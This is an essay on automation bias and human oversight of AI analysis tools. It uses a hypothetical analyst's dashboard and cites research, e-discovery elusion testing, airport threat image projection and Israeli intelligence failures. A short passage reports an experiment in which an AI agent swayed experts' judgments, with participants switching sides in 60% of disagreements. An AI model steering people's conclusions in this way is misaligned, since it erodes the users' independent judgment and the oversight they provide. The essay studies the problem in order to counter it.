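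Making a judgment first doesn't stop people from moving towards the software's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made one assessment alone and another with AI advice. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, they averaged 0.51, and they gave the advice more weight under time pressure. At that rate, Judith's own score of 60 for the southern port would still fall to about 36, as it did when she saw the dashboard's 12 first. But the centre would now have a record of the 60, so her supervisor could ask why she lowered it.

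Recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's can strengthen an analyst's attachment to a wrong view. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step didn't lengthen the task, but it did lead to missed corrections.

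Other research suggests why this might happen. People often discount advice that is far from their first judgment, according to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first. *What's the Difference?* (2026) notes that advice that agrees with a first judgment tends to make people more certain of it. An analyst who has already written "smugglers" may therefore resist the software's answer if it differs and become more confident if it matches. But people don't always keep to their first judgment. In Anthropic's experiment, participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed, Mediafax reported.

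Whether the procedure helps depends on whether Judith or the system is more often right. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions about familiar plots, Judith is right 80% of the time and the system 90%, and that their errors are independent. On unfamiliar plots, she is right 50% of the time and the system 10%. The table shows how often her final answer is right if she keeps her own view in 20% or in 60% of their disagreements.

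| | Keeps her view in 20% | Keeps her view in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar plots | 88% | 84% |
| Unfamiliar plots | 18% | 34% |

If all errors are equally harmful, the added stubbornness reduces total harm only when more than one case in five is unfamiliar. If one in 100 is unfamiliar, errors on those cases would have to do about 25 times as much harm as errors on familiar ones. That is plausible for attacks on ports, but less so for routine fraud claims.

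### Direct answers and the case for each option

If the analyst records her own judgment first, she sees the AI's answer later. A more ambitious approach is to give her the material for a decision without a recommendation. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the researchers behind Anthropic's experiment propose that agents present the strongest arguments on both sides or ask for the user's position first, but their experiment tested neither proposal.

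In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system that showed evidence for and against each possible answer. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They also under-relied on it slightly more than people who received a recommendation.

Other formats show the analyst the steps of the work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which software divided a data analysis into subgoals and assumptions that users could edit. This made it easier for them to check and steer the result. For the farm data, an agent could have listed its preference for yield per hectare as an assumption, with a button to change it. There is less support for withholding part of an answer. In another study that *AI Watchdog* cites, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with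 giving no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

Two-sided text has its own problems. If the software writes a case for and a case against an attack on each of the twelve ports, Judith has 24 paragraphs to read every morning, and nearly every case for an attack will be wrong. She may soon skip them all. Giving both sides equal space can also make lopsided evidence look balanced. Wang and colleagues cite a study of social media discussions in which AI summaries led readers to see polarised threads as balanced. Order matters too. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that people rely more on a system and make more errors when they see its strengths before its weaknesses. An agency could randomise which case comes first, but it would still have to decide when to include the weaker case.

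### Steps that require thought before acceptance

Cognitive forcing means making people take a step that stops them from quickly accepting an output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to aviation and medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Judith might have to write one reason a score could be wrong before the dashboard lets her copy the score into a report. Recording a first judgment is also a forcing step.

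According to *AI Watchdog*, such steps have reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations have. However, three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The steps worked particularly badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the people an agency most wants to slow down.

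The steps that reduced overreliance most were often the ones that users found frustrating or cumbersome. If Judith gets frustrated and learns to type "none" in every box, that can defeat the purpose. Writing a reason for each of the fifty reports would take her 25 minutes at half a minute each, so it makes more sense to require one only when she is about to warn a port or clear it.

Giving analysts more time may help. *What's the Difference?* describes an experiment in which people who had 25 seconds for a decision disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people who had 10. An extra 15 seconds on each of fifty reports would take twelve and a half minutes. A compulsory pause probably helps less than a lighter workload, because an analyst with calls to return will spend the pause thinking about them.

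### Explanations, confidence figures and source links

An explanation helps only if the analyst uses it to check the output, and checking has to be worth the effort. *AI Watchdog* found across five studies with 731 participants that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem alone. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* found that people in a hiring task failed to dismiss wrong advice even when the system explained its predictions more fully.

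A language model's explanation can increase overreliance, because fluent reasons are persuasive whether or not they are right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people and found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

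Links from each claim to its source fit this pattern because they make checking faster. When each check took ten minutes, Judith stopped checking red scores after 17 correct ones. If a link to the exact passage, with its date, cut a check to one minute, checking would be worthwhile until the chance of an error fell below one in 180. By the same rule of succession, she would then stop only after 179 correct scores.

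That calculation assumes that she will check more often if checking is easier. Analysts probably open few sources already, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see AI summaries are less likely to click on the links that follow. Showing the source sentence beside the claim would remove the need to click. Neither the link nor the displayed sentence would reveal the harbour pilot's discarded note, because both can only show material that the summary used.

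A confidence figure is meant to help the analyst judge when checking is worthwhile. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that displaying a model's confidence helped people match their trust to its reliability, but this alone did not improve their decisions. People also need knowledge that the model lacks, so that they have something better to rely on when its confidence is low.

The figure also has to measure the right thing. In the study of social media summaries, readers conformed more to the majority when they were shown what percentage of commenters agreed. A label such as "46 of 50 reports describe a quiet coast" could similarly lead Judith to dismiss the four about boats. The label "routine exercise, 92%" would be less misleading as "92% if the cause is an exercise, a relief delivery or smuggling". That wording is accurate, though no experiment has shown that analysts would take the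 condition into account.

### The hiring-dashboard experiment

The closest test of an ordinary AI dashboard comes from hiring. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, choose five of ten applicants for a marketing job and then five of ten for a job managing a psychosocial facility. Participants had up to ten minutes for each job.

The dashboard's first level showed all ten applicants with an assessment of each. The second gave details of education, experience and personality, and the third contained a transcript of each applicant's conversation with a chatbot. For each job, the researchers planted three errors, which participants could discover only on the second level. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister".

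Participants received one of three instructions. One group read only how the dashboard worked. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information. The third read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. Half the participants saw a single matching percentage for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

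| | Basic instruction | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Rating of own decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning made people check more, at least on some measures, but it did not significantly improve their choices. In the second task, the clear increase in checking was on the third level, which had no planted errors. The warned group still rated its own decisions significantly higher than the basic group rated its own. A warning that raises confidence without raising accuracy might make an agency's analysts harder to correct.

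Telling people they were responsible had no significant effect on checking or on choices, much like the imposed accountability in the airline simulation. Separate ratings led to about as many correct choices as a single percentage did (4.28 against 4.17 for the first job, and 4.43 against 4.26 for the second). Kupfer and colleagues still recommend using data that is less aggregated to improve decisions, but their results don't go that far.

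The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. For the first job, the warned group made 0.29 more correct choices, with a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, and a group that already gets four out of five right has little room to improve. People who opened more second-level pages chose better, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.49, but they may have been more careful to begin with. *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment by some of the same researchers, in which neither stressing responsibility nor explaining the AI's possible shortcomings changed how strongly wider searching was associated with better selection.

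### Practice with deliberate failures

Trainees who have seen the system make an error have better reason to check it than those who have only read a warning. Kupfer and colleagues cite several laboratory studies in which participants experienced failures of an automated aid during training and relied on it less afterwards. In one of these, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced rare failures in training checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, although the training did not eliminate overreliance.

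The effect might fade as an analyst sees more correct scores. Suppose Judith's training includes 20 scores, two of them wrong. By the rule of succession, she estimates the error rate at 3 in 22, or 14%. If every score at work is then correct, she will stop checking after 33 of them rather than 17. Regular refresher sessions would keep her checking for longer, but they would take up her time and lead to some unnecessary checks if the real error rate is low.

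Realistic failures are also hard to invent. A trainee who practises on old stories that look new will learn to check dates, which won't help her when the filter discards a note written in dialect. Training should therefore include omissions as well as false alerts. It should also include plenty of correct outputs, so that analysts don't learn to reject everything.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

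Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is Richards Heuer's method for countering confirmation bias. An analyst lists every reasonable explanation and then the evidence, including things she would expect to see but doesn't. She puts both in a matrix and checks each item of evidence against every explanation before moving to the next item. She removes items that fit all the explanations equally well. She then ranks the explanations by how much evidence conflicts with them, since a wrong explanation can also fit many facts. She tests how far the result depends on one or two items, reports the likelihood of every explanation, and names future events that would change her mind.

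For the unlit boats in the south, Judith's matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Fuel smuggling | Night fishing | Attack preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats anchor unlit near the terminal every night | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| The boats carry no nets | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| The terminal has lost no fuel | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| The dashboard scores the port at 12 | Fits | Fits | Fits |

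The last row is a useful check on automation bias. The software discarded the pilot's note, so it would have scored the port at 12 whatever the boats were doing. Judith can remove the row.

Attack preparation now has no conflicts, smuggling has one and fishing has two. But counting conflicts ignores how common each explanation is and how strong each conflict is. Suppose smuggling is 30 times as common as attack preparation on this coast, and the terminal's report is three times as likely if the boats belong to attackers as it is if they belong to smugglers. Smuggling is then still ten times as likely as attack preparation, so Judith would be wrong to report attack preparation as the most likely explanation.

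The method takes time as well. A matrix of six explanations and thirty reports has 180 cells, which take an hour and a half to fill in at 30 seconds each. A language model could do so in seconds, but then its misreadings and omissions would enter the matrix too.

Controlled tests of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) are discouraging. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, compared intelligence analysts who had just trained in ACH with analysts from the same cohort who used no set method. Both groups estimated the probabilities of several hypotheses in a problem with a calculable answer. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the other group was slightly more accurate and its probabilities were more consistent with one another. However, statistically adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to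 100% and then averaging them across analysts reduced the mean error by 61%.

*The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how fifty analysts worked. Those trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps, the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have increased inconsistency and error. The two papers appear to draw on the same experiment, so they are probably one adverse result rather than two. An earlier, smaller study, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008), found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without professional experience of analysis.

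For unmodelled events, the main value of ACH may be that it prompts analysts to think of a hypothesis they would have missed, but a problem that supplies the hypotheses can't show whether it does. Judith could get some of that value with less effort by listing the explanations and asking what each would predict, without the counting.

### A revised screen for Judith

The map on a revised dashboard would start without colours. Judith would read five random reports and enter a score for each port before the software's scores appeared beside hers. The table separates features that researchers have tested in some form from those that are only proposals. The times are rough guesses.

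| Feature | Status | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Five source reports before the summary | Order tested on shoppers by Wang and colleagues; the random sample is a proposal | 5 |
| Her own score for each port first | Tested on radiologists; reduced agreement with right and wrong advice | 4 |
| A written reason when her final score is far from her first | Forcing steps tested elsewhere, with mixed results; this trigger is a proposal | 6 |
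| The case for and against, at amber and red ports only | Similar format tested by Le and colleagues; this version is a proposal | 4 |
| The source sentence and date beside each claim | Sources tested by Kim and colleagues; this layout is a proposal | 10 |
| Percentages that name the causes they cover | Proposal | 0 |
| Grey for a port that has stopped sending reports | Proposal | 0 |

The total is 29 minutes, or about 6% of an eight-hour shift, plus occasional practice with failures. Judith could read 29 more reports in that time. Grey ports take almost none of her time and would have revealed the broken data link in the south. An agency could reasonably add them without waiting for an experiment.

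The other features need testing together because they could interfere with one another. Five random reports will usually describe a quiet coast, so Judith may enter twelve low scores and then defend them against a correct red alert. Letting her enter a range, such as 10 to 50, might make it easier for her to revise her scores, but this is also only a proposal.

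## Testing for what the system misses

Apart from the grey ports, every feature of the revised screen works on reports that the filter kept. Judith could read all 800 of them, judge each one correctly, and still not know whether the filter had discarded two relevant reports or 200. Either way, 18 of the 800 would be relevant and the screen would look the same, but the filter's recall would be 90% in the first case (18 of 20) and 8% in the second (18 of 218). To estimate how many relevant reports the filter discarded, somebody has to read some of the discarded reports.

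### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers have this problem on a larger scale. In an American lawsuit, each side has to give the other its relevant documents, and often uses software to find them among hundreds of thousands of emails. An elusion test estimates how many the software missed. The searching side draws a random sample of the documents the search discarded, and a person reads them and counts the relevant ones. Dividing that count by the size of the sample gives the elusion rate, and multiplying the rate by the total number of discarded documents gives an estimate of how many relevant ones were missed. The two sides then look at the missed documents and decide whether to revise the search.

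The test works for any kind of filter. Lawyers commonly use it with software that learns from examples, but according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*, a judge also required it for a plain keyword search.

Judith's centre should also hide the software's scores from whoever reads the sample. A reader who sees "discarded, relevance 3" above a note will tend to judge it irrelevant, and automation bias will distort the test meant to expose the filter's errors. The easiest way to prevent this is to mix in some reports that the filter kept, without revealing which are which. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, a professional association for specialists in legal document searches, recommends sampling the accepted documents too, because an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. A mixed pile also gives the reader relevant reports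 to find, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

A patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over emails, issued the *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* in July 2023. Deal Genius had read a random 2,397 of the roughly 590,000 documents its search had discarded and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The discarded pile later grew to 662,502 documents, and Favro projected that about 530 of them were relevant. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the estimate is very rough, with a 95% range of about 70 to 2,000.

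O2COOL then proposed a new search, which replaced the term for "infringe" in an earlier query with two people's surnames. The search found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test. But the sample covered only 0.4% of the pile, so even a perfectly drawn one would miss all 28 about nine times in ten, and 28 is well below 530. His stronger objection was that the pile seemed to include a huge number of emails from outside the period at issue, which made a random sample less likely to include the relevant ones. He ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a second search on the same surnames.

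The sample had given a rough idea of how much was missing, and people who knew which names mattered then searched for it and found some. Judith's centre could do the same. If a sample turned up the harbour pilot's note, she could search the discards for the other words he used for a boat.

Some lawyers agree in advance to end the search if the elusion rate is low, such as 2%. That rule would be useless for Judith because only 0.2% of her incoming reports are relevant, so software that discarded all 10,000 would pass. Favro warns that the parties may need further searches despite a low rate when relevant documents are rare.

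### The rule of three

Suppose Judith reads 300 random discards and finds nothing relevant. If the true share of relevant reports in the pile is $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^{300}$. Her 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%. For a sample of $n$ reports,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 reports the limit is about 1%, so up to 92 relevant reports may remain among her 9,200 discards. If a stricter filter had discarded 9,900, the figure would be about 99. Since the filter found 18, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with a recall of only 16%.

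Checking a sample of 300 discarded reports is a very weak test when relevant reports are this rare. Even if the filter had discarded all 20 of the day's relevant reports, about half of such samples would contain none of them.

Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean readings. At a minute each, that is 500 hours, or more than 62 of Judith's shifts. One day's pile is too small, so she would have to combine samples from many days, which assumes that the filter and the incoming material stay much the same. After a major software update, she should start counting again. Even a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows almost one missed report a day.

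Lawyers' favourite sample size, 2,399 documents, doesn't help here. It gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on it. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) suggests it would be more direct to call this a random sample of about 2,400. A two-point margin is fine for a share near 50%, but missed reports make up 0.02% of Judith's pile. By the rule of three, finding none in a sample of 2,399 would still allow for 11 or 12 missed reports a day, and reading the sample would take her a week.

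These limits also assume that the reader recognises every relevant report. If she recognises 70% of them, the limit for 300 readings rises from 1% to 1.4%. She will also overlook weak reports that matter only in combination, because she will almost never see two of them together in a random sample.

Another method uses the overlap between several searches. If most of the relevant reports turned up in only one search, there are probably many more that turned up in none. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number unseen as roughly

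$$\frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of relevant items found exactly once and $f_2$ the number found exactly twice. With eight found once and four found twice, about eight remain. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applied Chao's estimates to document review and reports that they worked well in simulations. For Judith the estimate would be too low if every search had the same blind spot. Three searches in the standard language can overlap almost perfectly and all miss the dialect.

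### Sampling by source, language or novelty

Judith can improve her chances of finding a missed report by sampling more heavily from the kinds of reports she suspects the system handles badly. Suppose 400 of the 9,200 discards are in dialect, and both missed reports are among them. A plain random sample of 300 has a 6% chance of including at least one. If she takes 100 of the 300 from the dialect reports, the chance is 44%.

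This weakens the test of the other 8,800 reports, because she now has only 200 readings for them. If all 200 are clean, the limit for that group is 1.5%, or 132 reports.

She also has to weight the results. The estimate for the whole pile is

$$\text{missed} = \sum_h N_h \frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

where $N_h$ is the number of discards in group $h$, $n_h$ the number she read and $x_h$ the number that were relevant. One relevant report among the 100 in dialect stands for four. If she forgot the weights and treated it as one find in 300, she would estimate 31.

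This kind of sampling, called stratified sampling, works when somebody already suspects the right group and the software can identify it. A language detector may label the pilot's note as standard language with spelling mistakes, which would put the note in the large group. Sampling by source is less prone to such errors because the centre knows which consulate sent each report. Sampling by novelty is the most attractive option but the least dependable, because the detectors that would pick out unfamiliar reports miss many of them. It makes sense to keep at least half the sample purely random in case the suspicion is wrong.

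### Threat image projection

An organisation can place an artificial case, called a seeded test item, in the normal workflow to test whether Judith would notice a relevant report that did reach her. A sample of discards does not test this. Schwaninger and Wales write in *One year later* that the psychologist Donald Broadbent was already discussing seeded test items in 1964 for people who monitored radar screens or inspected factory goods.

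Airports have the most experience with this kind of testing. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted picture. *Threat Image Projection*, a description by the US airport security agency, TSA, describes TIP as a way to keep officers attentive and evaluate them.

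TIP does the second job reasonably well. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years at one European airport. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real weapons and dummy threats of the same kinds through X-ray screening in their bags. Screeners who did better on the projected threats also did better on the covert tests. The average chance of catching a smuggled item was 79%. For a screener at that level, a TIP score one standard deviation higher would go with a chance of about 85%.

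The absolute scores are too high, because the screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the smuggled ones. One reason may be that some projections look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images from an airport where the TIP hit rate was 88%. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

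Flaws in the fake images seem to have only a small effect on the miss rate. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 83 other screeners searched the same images. They found threats more easily when these lay at an odd angle to the rest of the contents, but the researchers estimate that removing this fault would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

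It is much less certain whether TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports an experiment in which 71 professional screeners searched one set of images with threats in 12.5% of them and another with threats in 50%. At the higher rate, they found a larger share of the threats but also raised more false alarms. Buser concludes that they had become more willing to report a threat but no better at telling threats from harmless objects. Both rates are far above the 1% to 4% that airports use.

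Other attempts had similar results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and his colleagues tried in the laboratory. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people detect rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

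More false alarms may be acceptable at an airport, where each one usually means a few minutes spent searching a bag. But the airport data can't show how many more false alarms TIP causes. The TIP system in the four-year study only counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and they rejected many of those for liquids and laptops. The study also had no group of screeners who worked without TIP.

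Seeding can also do harm. Buser and colleagues warn that once the system indicates that a suspicious bag contains no projected threat, a screener may wrongly assume the bag is safe. An analyst who expects every odd report to be a test could make the same mistake.

### Seeded reports on a dashboard

Judith's centre could insert invented reports at the collection stage and follow each one through the system. Suppose it inserts 40 notes about suspicious boats over two months. The filter keeps 36 of them, the ranking puts 18 of those on the daily list of fifty, 11 get into a summary, and Judith follows up 8. The centre can then estimate the loss at each stage and see that the ranking loses the most notes. Inserting the notes directly into Judith's list would test only her part of the process.

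The centre has to delete the invented reports before clicks on them affect the ranking or another agency mistakes one for a real report. It also needs many of these reports before it can judge individuals. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for someone's job. At one invented report per working day, Judith would need five months to reach 100.

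The main limit of seeded tests is that designers can include only threats they have imagined. A centre that seeds bombings, hijackings and smuggling could record a 95% hit rate for years and learn nothing about how well it detects plans to jam ships' satellite navigation. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of test items that represents the things screeners have to detect. That is sound advice for known threats such as knives, but a library can't represent attacks that nobody has thought of.

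Outsiders can add to the list. A harbour pilot would probably write different test reports than a software team in the capital would, and he would write them in his own dialect. Another partial answer is to teach people what normal looks like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned 14 categories of harmless item and no threats.

### Exercises in which the dashboard fails

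An analyst who has never worked through a failure may not recognise one. Some engineers cause failures on purpose for this reason. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's own working servers at random during office hours, when people are there to repair whatever breaks. A warning centre should be at least as careful and keep a second analyst on the full feed during any exercise.

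The simplest exercise is to cut the feed from one port and measure how long the analysts take to notice. The rule of three gives a standard to compare them with. If notes arrive independently at an average of $\lambda$ a day, the chance of receiving none for $t$ days is

$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

which falls to 5% when $t = 3/\lambda$. For the port that used to send twenty notes a day, that is less than four hours. For a port that sends one note every two days, it is six days. With twelve ports, a 5% limit would cause constant false alarms, but waiting twice as long cuts the chance to 0.25%. Real notes bunch together and stop at weekends, so the centre should set its limits from its own records. If Judith takes three weeks to notice that the busy port has gone silent, she needs an automatic alarm more than she needs a reprimand.

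A second exercise tests whether the analyst notices a wrong output. On a copy of yesterday's dashboard, a trainer changes one port's score from 70 to 12 and leaves the underlying reports unchanged. The trainer then checks the log to see how many sources she opened before filing her assessment and how long she took to question the score. She may have opened a report without taking it in, so the trainer should also ask her what it said.

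In the third exercise, analysts work without the dashboard. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could erode the skills they need in an emergency. Judith could similarly spend four hours with the raw reports from a past day for which the centre knows the answer. The centre counts how many of the relevant reports she finds and checks whether she reaches the right judgment. If a colleague works through the same day with the dashboard, the centre also learns how much the software adds.

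One such result means little. If Judith finds four relevant reports in March and two in June, chance could easily explain the drop. The centre would have to combine several analysts' results over a year or more before concluding that unaided skill was declining.

### A schedule for Judith's team

Suppose Judith has four colleagues, so the team works 200 hours a week. The hours in the table are rough guesses that add up to about ten and a half a week, or 5% of the team's time.

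| Test | Hours a week | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each analyst reads 12 random discards a day, mixed with kept reports | 5 | The filter's average losses, including kinds nobody expected | A rare loss in any one week; reports that matter only in combination |
| The team reads 100 discards a week from dialects, small sources and unfamiliar material | 1.7 | Concentrated losses in those groups | Losses in groups nobody suspected or the software mislabelled |
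| Ten invented reports a week, inserted at collection | 1.7 | Which stage loses known kinds of report, and whether analysts notice the rest | Kinds nobody imagined |
| A cut feed or a wrong score once a month | 0.3 | Slow or missing reactions to these failures | Subtler errors, such as a dropped "may" |
| Half a day without the dashboard each quarter | 1.5 | A large loss of unaided skill, after a year or more | Small changes; one analyst's decline |
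| A covert scenario twice a year, which outsiders send through real sources | 0.4 | Breaks anywhere from collection to the warning | How often such breaks occur |

At the rate in the first row, the team reads 300 discards a week, or about 15,000 a year. If the filter misses two relevant reports a day, the team should find about three of them over the year. If the team finds none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 5,000, or just under two missed reports a day. A second year with no misses found would bring the total to the 30,000 readings needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

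If the centre can run only one of these tests, it should probably choose the random sample, because nobody has to guess in advance what the filter is missing. None of the first three tests can find a report that nobody sent. The covert scenario might reveal that a report is missing, but only if the outsiders happen to choose a port where the harbour pilot has stopped sending them.

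## Giving dissent and outside warnings a route to decisions

A test that finds a missed report is useful only if somebody acts on the report. Suppose Judith's random sample turns up the harbour pilot's note, and she tells her managers that someone may be planning an attack in the south. They have spent months reading about smugglers in the north, largely in briefings she wrote, and the port's score is still 12. They thank her but leave the assessment unchanged. Intelligence services failed to act on such warnings long before they had dashboards, and Israel's have done so twice with grave consequences.

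### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had received many warnings in the preceding days, according to the official inquiry by the Agranat Commission (1974). But its analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to hit Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The commission calls this theory "the conception". Because of it, the analysts explained an unprecedented build-up on both fronts as an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria. The day before the war, they still rated its probability as low or even "lower than low".

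The director of military intelligence had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves, and the commission found that he had no grounds for this. The army relied on the promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular forces alone. He finally gave the warning at about 4:30 a.m. and said that the attack would come at 6 p.m., but it came at about 2 p.m.

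The head of research testified that he had been flexible about the conception and reassessed it from time to time. The commission read his department's documents and found that the evaluations in them had never departed from the conception. People are probably poor judges of their own openness. A supervisor who wants to know whether Judith still takes the south seriously should read what she has filed about it instead of asking her.

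The commission treated the forecast and the precautions as separate questions. It held that the chief of staff should have recommended a large mobilisation on the day before the war, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. A decision maker can act on a warning without believing it, as long as the precaution isn't too burdensome.

### Israel in October 2023

Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 250. The Israeli army again had a theory that made an attack seem unlikely. Its own investigation found that it had assumed Hamas neither wanted a large-scale war nor was preparing for one, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025).

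An expert committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman surveyed 25 earlier inquiries, interviewed 80 officials and reported in November 2025. It concluded that proper analysis of the intelligence Israel already had should have led to an alert, according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*.

That intelligence included Hamas's invasion plan, which Israel obtained in 2022 and called "Jericho Wall". At a General Staff meeting that July, Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations based on the plan, but no action followed, Ynet reported. The officer who headed the division on 7 October had never been briefed on the plan, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*. An organisation can apparently lose a warning when someone new takes over a post, even if nobody rejected the warning.

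A non-commissioned officer known in the press as "V", who served in Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilians and military targets, according to Lawfare. The American research institute IDA quotes an e-mail in which V wrote that the plan no longer existed only on paper. A lieutenant colonel responded to V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Commanders also ignored reports of unusual training from soldiers who watched the border and civilian volunteers who listened to Hamas communications, according to The Conversation's *How new reports reveal Israeli intelligence underestimated Hamas and other key weaknesses*.

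On the night before the attack, at least five warning signs came in, including the activation of dozens of mobile phone SIM cards in Gaza. Officials found a plausible explanation for each, mainly that similar things had happened before, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Finkelman, who by then led the Southern Command, consulted military intelligence and the Shin Bet security service. He told his superiors that everyone thought an attack in the next few hours was very unlikely, Israel Hayom (2026) reported.

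Their reasoning had some basis. Suppose each of the five signs appears on one quiet night in ten. If the signs were independent, all five would coincide on one quiet night in 100,000, or about once in 270 years, so seeing them together would be extremely alarming. But a single exercise could produce all five. If Hamas held such an exercise every fifty nights, the combination would be 2,000 times as common, and nearly every night it appeared would pass without an attack. An attacker can therefore hide his preparations by holding exercises first. In 2022, Finkelman had named a drill as a possible disguise.

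A standing precaution might have solved this problem, but arguing harder about the probability would not have. In this example, raising the alert on every night with all five signs would have disturbed about seven nights a year. The agencies' agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because they shared the assumption that Hamas did not want a war.

### What failed in 2023

Israel relied heavily on a border barrier and had reduced the number of troops there, according to Fox News. Ynet's *IDF probe* reports that Hamas struck the intelligence-gathering systems around one outpost when the attack began. Losing sensors made the attack harder to resist, but it doesn't explain why officers who had the plan and V's e-mails did so little beforehand.

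The assumption about Hamas explains more of that. Rank probably mattered too, since The Cipher Brief reports that hierarchy and low regard for women and junior staff suppressed dissent. But rank can't be the whole explanation, because Finkelman was a general and his 2022 order had no effect either.

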